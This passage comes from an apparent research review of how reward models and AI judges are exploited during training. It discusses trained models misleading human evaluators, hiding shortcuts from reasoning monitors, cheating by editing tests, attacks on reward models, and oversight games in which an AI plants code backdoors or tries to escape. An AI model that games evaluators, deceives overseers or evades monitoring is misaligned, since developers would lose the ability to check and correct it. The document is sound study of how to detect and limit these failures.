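Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more money for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

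| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved their work more often. People used all the available time on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so people relied even more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

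In one example, the model's program before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the kind of test people tried first. After training, its program for the same problem passed every test its human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The later program was worse and harder for a person to reject, although anyone with the full set of tests would have found the error immediately.

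Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which was whether the answer or program was correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the ordinary rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

They then tried a probe that almost perfectly detected flawed code from another model, which other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when it saw a trigger. The probe did little better than guessing on programs from their own trained model. So both the probe and people missed the errors that training had selected, although neither had been part of the training reward. A different probe might do better, and the people worked under tight time limits.

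The same thing can happen when the check covers a model's written reasoning. If training penalises the model for discussing shortcuts there, it may learn to stop mentioning them but still take them.

### Is the cause selection or the evaluator's size?

A larger evaluator's remaining errors can be subtler on average because it removes more of the obvious ones, even if it makes no new errors. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 wrong answers, of which 800 are obvious and 200 subtle. A small evaluator wrongly accepts 10% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones. A larger evaluator accepts 1% and 60%. A person then reviews everything accepted and catches all the obvious errors and a quarter of the subtle ones.

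The last column shows what might happen if the policy then trained against the larger evaluator until only 100 of its 1,000 wrong answers were obvious. All these numbers are invented.

| | Small evaluator | Larger evaluator | Larger evaluator, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors accepted | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| Subtle errors accepted | 160 | 120 | 540 |
| Errors the person misses | 120 | 90 | 405 |
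| Share of accepted errors the person misses | 50% | 70% | 75% |

Replacing the small evaluator with the larger one raises the share of errors that the person misses from 50% to 70%. But the larger evaluator accepts fewer errors of both kinds, and the person misses fewer in total. A developer who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that the larger evaluator was worse.

After training, the evaluator and the person are exactly as good as before, but more than four times as many errors get past both. The share hardly changes, so it is again a poor measure of the danger. The policy has learned to write more of the errors that its evaluator accepts, and in this example the person also misses most of those. If the person and the evaluator had different weaknesses, training could just as easily produce errors that the person found obvious, like the empty responses that Zhao and colleagues'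 judge accepted.

Wen and colleagues' result belongs with this last column. Their main experiments compare the same kind of policy before and after training and don't vary the evaluator's size. They therefore show errors becoming subtle through selection. Zhou and colleagues changed the solver, and Gorbett and colleagues changed how they read a model's verdict. None of these comparisons shows whether a larger evaluator makes subtle errors that a smaller one would avoid.

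Goel and colleagues provide a little evidence about the size of the judge. They had nine judges grade other models' written answers without a reference answer. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, the 72B Qwen2.5 judge accepted 71% of answers from the 7B Qwen2.5 model but 67% from a 70B Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

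Adjusted for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.60 for Qwen2.5's 7B judge and 0.42 for its 72B judge, 0.65 for Llama 3.1's 8B judge and 0.45 for its 70B judge, and 0.65 for both sizes of Gemma 2. The larger judge therefore favoured similar models less in two families and no more in the third. This is weak evidence against the idea that a larger judge's errors are necessarily harder for similar models to expose, because the experiment measured favouritism in scores and didn't have anyone look for the errors.

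A direct test would use evaluators of several sizes from one family, trained on the same data. Each would judge the same responses from an untrained policy. Reviewers would then check the accepted responses in a fixed amount of time, without knowing which evaluator had accepted them. Comparing how many errors they missed would show the effect of evaluator size. The researchers would then train a copy of the policy against each evaluator and repeat the review at the same KL distance, to measure how much selection adds to the missed errors at each size. Counting those errors would require a separate source of truth, such as a full set of program tests. Wen and colleagues already had such tests and reviewers, so repeating their programming experiment with reward models of different sizes would be a practical place to start.

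## Comparing size with other ways to reduce exploitable errors

Developers have to choose an evaluator without waiting for that test, and a larger one is only one of several options, each of which reduces different errors. They could spend the same budget on more comparisons, adversarial training, several evaluators, or longer reasoning before each judgement. They could also keep the evaluator they have and optimise against it less.

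Increasing an evaluator's size can bring diminishing returns. *DRT* (2026) trained policies to reason about images, using Qwen3 judges of 8B to 235B parameters to assess the reasoning. Policies trained with judges of at least 14B parameters scored within one point of the policy trained with the 235B judge. The larger judges mainly made the reasoning more compact.

### Several evaluators

An ensemble is a group of evaluators whose scores the developer combines, hoping a response that fools one won't fool the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. It used five copies of a reward model, trained on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

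Suppose the five models score a flawed response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score a better response 2.5. The flawed response averages 3, so averaging selects it. Its lowest score is 2, and its average minus half the variance is 1, so both cautious rules select the better response.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, using best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses. The ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a typical single model, or 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, but the cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation completely, while a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality. Ensembles still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters,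 so their benefit adds to that of size. Ensembles need no new pretraining, although one with five members takes five times as much computation to score each response.

However, the members often share errors because they usually start from the same pretrained language model. If that model represents confident wording and correctness in similar ways, every member may learn to reward confidence. A new random seed changes the order of the comparisons and the starting values of the scoring layer, but not what the model learned in pretraining.

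*Helping or Herding?* pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, others with the same pretraining rated its choices much more highly than those with different pretraining did, even at the largest size. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than those whose members shared it, but they are expensive and still rewarded some errors. For example, policies rewarded for factual summaries made them too short, and policies rewarded for helpfulness overused stock formats. These errors may have remained because all the members learned from the same comparisons.

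Adding members to an ensemble can't remove an error they all share. If each member's errors have variance v and correlate at r with every other member's, averaging k members leaves a variance of v(r + (1 − r)/k). With r = 0.6, five members leave 68% of the original variance, and a hundred still leave 60%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as members are added, training converges on the policy that best satisfies their average reward, including any bias they share.

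Ensembles make independent errors rarer and less severe, but they don't help detect errors that all their members share. When an ensemble fails, all its scores can rise while the responses become longer or more formulaic. Detecting this requires a person or an evaluator with different training.

### Training on responses that fool the evaluator

An early remedy changed the training data without searching for the evaluator's weaknesses. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 7B reward models, given two similar questions, could match each to its own answer. The models succeeded 53.6% of the time and people 82.8%. Replacing words in the training responses with synonyms, and averaging each score with those of similar training examples, raised the models' accuracy only to 57.3%. Policies trained with the more consistent reward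 models still gave more useful responses.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) searched for errors directly with a method called Adv-RM, which trains an attacking policy to write responses that one reward model scores above its usual average and a second scores very low. Disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with gold reward among the attacker's responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses. Extreme disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a bad response, but penalising every small disagreement mostly adds noise.

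The attack worked on reward models with 27B, 70B and 340B parameters. People agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled attacks, respectively. The 27B model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70B model to gibberish in the middle of long texts, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. The models differ in more than size, but even the largest made errors that a reader would easily notice.

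Shared pretraining may also have caused another judge to miss some of these errors. A 405B Llama model detected only 24% of the attacks on the 70B reward model, which is built on Llama, while DeepSeek-R1 detected 71%. The Llama judge detected 82% of the attacks on the 340B reward model, which isn't built on Llama.

To repair an 8B reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 attack responses with ordinary responses labelled as better, then retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. In tests with a gold model, their peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality began to decline later. The process took three times as much computation. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made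 the policies worse, probably because the attacks were too similar. The method also can't find errors that both reward models share.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training against some attacks protects against others. They combined several kinds of adversarial training in a 3B reward model. Most of the attacks below edited a rejected response up to 512 times to try to make it outscore a better one. The last attack inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good response and succeeded if the score rose at all.

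| Attack | Success before training | Success after training | Average edits needed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and simple word changes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 → 276 |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 → 272 |
| Swaps for plausible words | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 → 83 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% | – |

Swapping in plausible words, an attack the training hadn't included, still succeeded almost every time, though it needed more edits. So protection against one kind of attack doesn't reliably predict protection against another.

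Tamber and colleagues also used the method on an 8B reward model and trained policies against it. In one comparison, a language-model judge preferred the resulting policy on 46.1% of prompts and a policy trained with an ordinary reward model on 39.9%, with ties on the rest. A reward model with stronger adversarial training had a higher held-out loss than the ordinary one but produced better policies. This is further evidence against choosing a reward model by its held-out loss alone.

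Adversarial training mainly lowers the error rate. The remaining failures appear when a developer trains a new attacker or uses a different kind of search, as with KataGo, so repeating only the original attack would give false reassurance.

A related method is meant to make errors easier to detect. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. When they later trained a policy, they lowered the reward for responses the auditor flagged as suspicious. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress others. But a policy can learn to evade an auditor that affects its reward, so a developer would also need a check that isn't part of training.

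### Changing how the evaluator assigns scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tried to limit extreme scores. Ordinary training rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses, even after the model ranks them correctly. Hong and colleagues found that this makes some of the internal vectors used to compute scores much larger than others, which leads to overoptimisation. To discourage unusually large scores, they added a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero.

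With 8B reward models, policies trained this way wrote responses that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses. The change needs no new labels. It mainly makes errors less severe, by limiting how much one mistaken score can affect a policy. The wrong response can still score slightly higher than the right one, and a policy can exploit a small error that occurs often enough.

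*HARVE* edits a finished reward model without further training. A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal vector. HARVE takes pairs of responses in which the model preferred a flawed one and, for each kind of flaw, averages the difference between the two internal vectors. It then subtracts the part of the weights that points in the directions of these averages. The new weights are w − αPw, where w is the list of original weights, P is the projection onto those directions, and α controls the strength of the edit.

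Across eight reward models, the edit made them prefer the good response 21.1 points more often on the targeted kinds of flaw. The better of two fine-tuning attempts gained about 7 points. After editing, a 0.6B model beat an unedited 20B model in three of five categories and came within a point of the larger model on RM-Bench's hard questions. The two models belong to different families, but the comparison suggests that repairing known errors can make up for a large difference in size.

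The edit lowered the 20B model's accuracy on off-topic answers, which it hadn't targeted, from 66.8% to 63.7%. At α = 1 the targeted directions don't affect the score, and the best α was above 1 for all eight models, so the edited models penalise the corresponding features. A policy could respond by avoiding legitimate features that look similar. The HARVE paper doesn't train any policies with the edited models, so it isn't clear whether the gains would persist under optimisation.

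### Fresh comparisons and retraining

In iterated training, a developer collects comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrains the reward model on them, and then continues training the policy. This reduces the reward model's errors on the responses that the policy now writes. Collecting more comparisons of the original policy's responses may not reduce those errors.

Gao and colleagues derived the expected gain from their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d). They split the total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k and gains

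(d/k)(a − b·log(d/k))

Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, adding up the k rounds gives

d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

The first term is the result of a single round, so retraining adds b·d·log k. If a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 7.4, one round would end with a gold reward of about zero, and four rounds over the same distance would end with about 5.1.

The gain is proportional to b, so retraining helps a weaker evaluator more. If a larger evaluator has b = 0.4, its gold reward at the same distance rises from about 1.5 with one round to 5.6 with four. Its lead over the smaller evaluator shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, so retraining can partly substitute for size.

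The derivation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, that the distances add up, and that the formula holds for short distances. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down at short distances. If it didn't, splitting a fixed distance into more and more rounds would bring unlimited gains. The derivation leaves the ordinary noise in a unchanged.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds, but the gains shrank after about three, and some remained after four. If a and b were constant, stopping each round at its peak would produce the same gain every time, so the shrinking gains cast doubt on that assumption.

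The experiment doesn't test the formula cleanly, because the most reliable method restarted from the original policy in each round, so distances don't accumulate across rounds. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, as the formula assumes, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and its average gold reward stayed below zero in the last two rounds. But each round ran for 6,000 steps, long enough to do serious damage, whereas the formula's gain comes from keeping rounds short. The results support retraining in general but don't confirm that the gain grows with log k.

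Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data. Using only the newest comparisons also did much better than a single round, so how recent the comparisons were mattered as well as how many there were. Combining the reward models from different rounds into an ensemble added little with the 70-million-parameter models, but came close to pooling the data with the 160-million-parameter models.

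Average scores can hide remaining differences between proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues found that the two distributions diverged again at large KL distances, even in later rounds when the averages had moved closer. New comparisons also don't correct mistakes that the labellers keep making. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator updated together may settle on exploits that are harder to see. A developer should therefore have some responses checked by people who didn't label the training comparisons and who have more time or better tools.

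### A small evaluator that reasons or a large one that doesn't

A developer can also have a small judge write out its reasoning before each verdict. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens the judge reads and writes. A 70B judge that reads 1,000 tokens and answers immediately uses about as much computation as a 7B judge that reads the same text and writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning. The smaller judge usually takes longer because it has to write one token at a time.

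*J4R* (2025) comes closest to comparing size with reasoning. Its 7B judge, trained by reinforcement learning to reason, roughly matched the best larger judges on a benchmark of reasoning problems. On a second benchmark, it beat every larger judge when given matching computation, scoring 64.1 against 46.9 for one 32B judge. Some of the larger judges also write long explanations, so this doesn't compare a small judge that reasons with a large one that answers immediately. The judges' training also differed.

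Reasoning and size can also work together. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning improved judges of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, with the largest gains on difficult comparisons of chat responses. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) found that reasoning judges improved consistently from 7B to 32B parameters.

These benchmarks all use fixed responses. The reasoning judges in Raychev and colleagues' experiment did better on fixed responses but usually trained worse policies. Reasoning also made one small judge accept far more empty responses in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Longer reasoning gives people more to inspect, but a judge can write a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict. A developer who wants to save money with a small reasoning judge should test it by briefly training a policy with it and checking the results independently.

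### Limiting the optimisation

The remaining option is to give the policy less opportunity to exploit the evaluator's errors without correcting them. Developers can draw fewer responses in best-of-n, stop training earlier or add a KL penalty.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the penalty that prevented overoptimisation against a single reward model also kept the policy from improving as much. Aouad and colleagues' law suggests raising the limit only slowly as developers collect more comparisons, though nobody has tested this in policy training. The developer needs periodic scores from people, an answer key or an independently trained evaluator. If those scores stop rising while the training score keeps rising, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint, because Wolf and colleagues found that badly overoptimised policies were hard to repair.

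### Choosing where to spend the budget

These experiments used different models, tasks and measures of quality, so the options can't be ranked by their gains. Stopping early and discouraging extreme scores cost little, so they make sense at any size. If the policy's outputs now differ from those in the training comparisons, fresh labels are probably a better use of additional money than extra parameters. A larger evaluator makes more sense when the current one lacks the knowledge to judge the task, as small models do in difficult mathematics.

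| Option | Main effect | Evidence from trained policies | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger evaluator | Fewer errors, often less severe | Usually better policies within a family; little gain above 14B in *DRT* | Gross errors that persist or appear with size |
| Fresh comparisons | Fewer errors on the policy's current responses | Less overoptimisation over four rounds, with shrinking gains (Wolf and colleagues) | Mistakes the labellers keep making |
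| Adversarial examples | Fewer errors of the kinds found | Two to three times as many useful training steps (Bukharin and colleagues) | Other kinds of attack; errors shared with the model used in the search |
| Limiting extreme scores | Less severe errors | 40% shorter responses and a 7% higher win rate (Hong and colleagues) | Frequent errors with ordinary scores |
| Editing the scoring weights | Fewer errors of the targeted kinds | None for *HARVE* | Untargeted errors, some of which may increase |
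| Several evaluators | Fewer and less severe independent errors | Less overoptimisation, and none with a small KL penalty (Coste and colleagues) | Errors from shared pretraining or shared comparisons |
| Longer reasoning | Fewer errors on difficult fixed tests | Mixed; worse policies in most of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons | Convincing explanations for wrong verdicts |
| Less optimisation | Less harm from existing errors | Prevents overoptimisation at some cost in quality (Coste and colleagues) | Errors the policy can reach almost immediately |

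## Choosing an evaluator for a policy stronger than itself

Developers usually keep improving a policy after they have chosen its evaluator, so the policy may eventually become more capable than the evaluator. A developer can keep the same evaluator if its safety depends only on its own ability, but if its safety depends on the capability gap (the difference in ability between policy and evaluator), every improvement in the policy makes the evaluator less safe.

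### Is judging easier than producing?

One position is that a modest evaluator will suffice, because judging work is easier than producing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, offers some support. Three models wrote solutions and then judged their own steps, and people marked the same steps. The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would judge correctly exactly the share it had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything.

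Whether judging an answer is easier than producing one also depends on the task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that if a question has a single right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed one. With many right answers, producing one can be easier than checking one. For example, anyone can draw two networks of points and lines with different structures by giving them different numbers of lines, but checking someone else's pair can be hard if both networks have the same number. Essays and large programs also have many acceptable versions, so it is less clear that judging them is easier than writing them.

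The opposing position is that a stronger policy searches better, so it finds errors in the evaluator that weaker policies never found. Suppose a certain trick always fools the evaluator. A weak policy uses it once in a million responses and a strong one once in a thousand. Over 200,000 training responses, the weak policy has about an 18% chance of using it at all, while the strong one is almost certain to. Only the strong policy is likely to be rewarded for the trick and learn to repeat it.

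*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) agrees with Lyu and colleagues that an error matters only if the policy can reach it. In its experiment, the same policy was trained against several deliberately degraded verifiers, while an exact verifier scored every response. The policy exploited verifiers that were too generous towards behaviour it could reach. One verifier gave scores that were too low, by 0.31 in one run and 0.38 in another, yet the policy's true score rose from 0.73 to an average of 0.86, compared with 0.87 with the exact verifier.

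### When only the policy grows

Weakening the evaluator can't show whether its own ability or the gap between it and the policy matters, because both change at once. Wang cites an experiment in which the judge was weaker than the policy from the start, and weakening it further sped up hacking. Both explanations predict that result. To separate them, researchers have to change the policy and keep the evaluator fixed.

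In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine flawed, hand-written rewards in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose management and a video game. They varied the policies' size, among other measures of ability. With five of the rewards, more capable policies did worse on the true reward, and with four of those the drop was abrupt.

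In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all cars, which stood in for short commutes. Small policies let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger policies stopped the car before it could merge, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck. Testing the reward only with small policies would not have revealed this problem.

More capable policies didn't always do worse. In the video game, one reward favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger policies flew better and earned more points, the true measure. None of the nine rewards was a learned evaluator, so these results don't show whether learned evaluators would fail as abruptly.

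Recent tests on language models give mixed results. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL policies of 2B to 32B parameters to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their simplest reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A 235B model that played no part in this training then identified responses that exploited the reward. The share of such responses fell from 42.6% for the 2B policy to 18.3% for the 32B policy.

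Larger policies therefore exploited this reward less, but even at 32B, 54.9% of responses were worse than those from before reinforcement learning. A better reward, which also compared responses with a reference answer, lowered the share of exploitative responses to 25.5% at 2B and 11.9% at 32B. All these rewards were fixed rules, and even a small policy could easily discover that refusing earned a high reward, so a stronger policy's ability to search probably made little difference.

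The reinforcement learning algorithm also mattered. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase. As model size increased from 2B to 8B parameters, the share of exploitative responses fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO but stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a learned evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, to check medical answers against lists of criteria. At first, about 39% of the criteria that the evaluator newly marked as met were not met. This share rose by about 25 percentage points during training for policies of 7B, 14B and 32B parameters alike. Even so, the checkpoint with the highest training score had a reference score less than 2% below the best.

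Gao and colleagues' policies of two sizes also overoptimised about equally. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the largest policy declined earliest against a reasoning judge, but it also reached the highest peak. A developer who stops training in time can therefore still benefit from a stronger policy.

A policy's earlier training can matter more than its size in determining whether it cheats. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) had policies solve arithmetic puzzles by editing a program, and rewarded them if the program passed a test that they could also edit. When reinforcement learning came first, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on example solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating, before reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time, while Llama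 3.1 8B almost never did and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time.

These results may conflict because a stronger policy finds more exploits but needs them less. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid exploits, such as a file containing the solution, in text games and automatically recorded when a model used one. Most models cheated more as the games became harder. A policy that can solve a task honestly has less to gain from cheating. But developers tend to give stronger policies harder tasks, which could restore the incentive to cheat.

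### Games between weaker and stronger models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap directly with four games in which one model tries to get past another's oversight. They gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an attacker, using the Elo system from chess. If the attacker's rating is x points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

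1/(1 + 10^(x/400))

Equal ratings give a model a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point deficit gives it about 9%. The study used Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general ability, then fitted lines to show how much a model's rating in each role rose with that ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated oversight success with a 400-point general gap |
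|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately planted fault in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate looks much better than the other three, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four rates come from the fitted lines and allow for oversight in several steps. With several steps, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one, and every step has to succeed.

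Splitting the gap between overseer and policy into smaller steps doesn't always help. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If the overseer would win half the time across a 400-point gap, two 200-point steps would each succeed about 76% of the time, and both would succeed 58% of the time, so splitting the gap helps. If the overseer would win only 9% of the time, each step would succeed 24% of the time and both would succeed 6% of the time, so a single step is better.

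Backdoor Code gives some evidence on whether stronger models' errors are subtler. More capable attackers succeeded more often because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer. But these backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, and the attackers hadn't trained against the overseers, so the success rates don't predict how well an evaluator would work in reinforcement learning.

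Red-teaming experiments also suggest that the capability gap between models matters. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable attackers succeeded more often against the same targets, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If evaluators behave similarly, an evaluator that starts out well ahead of its policy could become much easier to fool as the policy catches up. But the targets were assistants that had to refuse requests, not evaluators. Four older models also resisted attacks far better than expected from their capability, so training can make up for some of the gap.

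### Training a strong evaluator with weak labels

A developer could respond to a stronger policy by training a larger evaluator. The difficulty is that people, or the smaller models they trust, may be unable to label the hard cases correctly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model can learn to judge better than its weak supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels and used its predictions, mistakes included, to train a large model. They also trained the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure was the performance gap recovered:

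(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60%, a strong model trained on its labels scores 62%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%, then the strong model has recovered 10% of the gap. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%.

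Reward models did much worse. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor wasn't much weaker than the model. Training a series of gradually larger models, each on labels from the one before, helped with chess puzzles but not with reward models. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as the model began to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

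More encouragingly, larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find human errors easier to imitate, because they will have learned so much about human behaviour. The experiment also measured only the reward model's accuracy and didn't train policies against it.

Later research examines why the method works. Goel and colleagues give the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%. This is possible if the two have learned different things, so a student may learn less from a supervisor that resembles it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses reward-model training mathematically and attributes the gain to what the strong model had already learned. Weak labels may therefore help little with cases that neither model has learned to handle.

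### Helping a weaker judge with debate

In a debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Each debater is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would otherwise miss. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

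Across nine tasks, debate gave more accurate judgements than consultancy when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned side. A judge that answers the question unaided is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, but offered little or no advantage on other tasks. Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, which is encouraging for oversight of stronger models.

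Consultancy was riskier when the consultant could choose which side to argue. The judge was equally convinced by correct and incorrect choices, so training on its verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. In debate, the judge rejected incorrect choices more often than in consultancy.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models on programming and visual logic puzzles. One strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem decided whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings, the judgements were clearly better with debate than when the judge heard only the proposer.

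The gap between the models' problem-solving abilities didn't predict which pairings would benefit from debate. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, yet debate raised the judge's score, an average of its performance on correct and incorrect answers, by 14 points. The 120B and 20B versions of gpt-oss were much closer, at 67.7% and 59.0% on the programming tasks, but debate brought no clear gain.

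Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked the answer at least 67% of the time without a critic, but at most 31% of the time with one. In the remaining verdicts with a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

In the successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so a developer could get the same benefit from one independent critique. Only five pairings were tested, so the two conditions are still a hypothesis. None of these experiments trained a policy on the judgements.

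### If the evaluator grows too, or is a copy

In Engels and colleagues' framework, equal gains in general ability for the overseer and the attacker don't necessarily keep oversight equally safe. Suppose an overseer currently wins half the time, and consider two made-up games. In the first, 400 points of general ability add 240 points to an overseer's rating and 160 to an attacker's, so if both models gain 400 points, the overseer wins more than half the time. In the second, the figures are reversed, and the same gains leave the overseer winning less than half the time.

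| | Overseer gains more | Attacker gains more |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model improves | 50% | 50% |
| Both gain 400 points of general ability | 61% | 39% |
| Only the attacker gains 400 points | 28% | 20% |

A constant gap between policy and evaluator can therefore become safer or more dangerous as both grow, depending on the task. Training results so far are encouraging. Rafailov and colleagues used one network as both policy and evaluator, and their larger models overoptimised less. But if more capable models share more mistakes, scaling both together will also make some errors harder for the evaluator to catch.

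If the policy grows but the evaluator doesn't, oversight becomes less reliable in both made-up games, but not necessarily in every real game. In Debate and Wargames, more general ability barely improved the attacker's rating. A fixed evaluator may also remain good enough for tasks where it can check everything that matters, such as whether a program passes a full set of tests.

A copy of the policy starts out as capable as the policy but shares its misconceptions. Suppose a policy answers 10% of questions wrongly, its copy misjudges 10% of the answers, and their errors correlate at 0.8. The copy then accepts 82% of the policy's wrong answers. A weaker evaluator that misjudges 20% of the answers, but whose errors correlate with the policy's at only 0.2, accepts 44% of the wrong answers. It also rejects 17% of the right answers, while the copy rejects 2%. A weaker evaluator with different training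 can therefore catch more errors than a copy.

Training soon changes the policy, so a frozen copy of it used as the evaluator can fall behind, while a copy that the developer keeps updating may learn the same exploits as the policy.

### Signs that a policy has outgrown its evaluator

The clearest warning of cheating is a training score that keeps rising while the score from an independent audit stays flat or falls. Khalifa and colleagues checked the arithmetic in every solution but never used that check in training. Among the models that learned to cheat, the training score rose as the share of genuine solutions fell sharply. A widening gap between the two scores isn't enough on its own to show cheating, because ordinary noise also makes an evaluator overstate real progress.

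A falling audit score shows that the evaluator has failed, but not that it failed because the policy is stronger. Zhao and colleagues' 72B judge failed against a 7B policy. To test whether a capability gap is the cause, a developer can train a weaker and a stronger policy against the same evaluator, on the same tasks and to the same KL distance. If the audit score falls only for the stronger policy, the gap is the more likely cause, provided that the two policies had similar earlier training.

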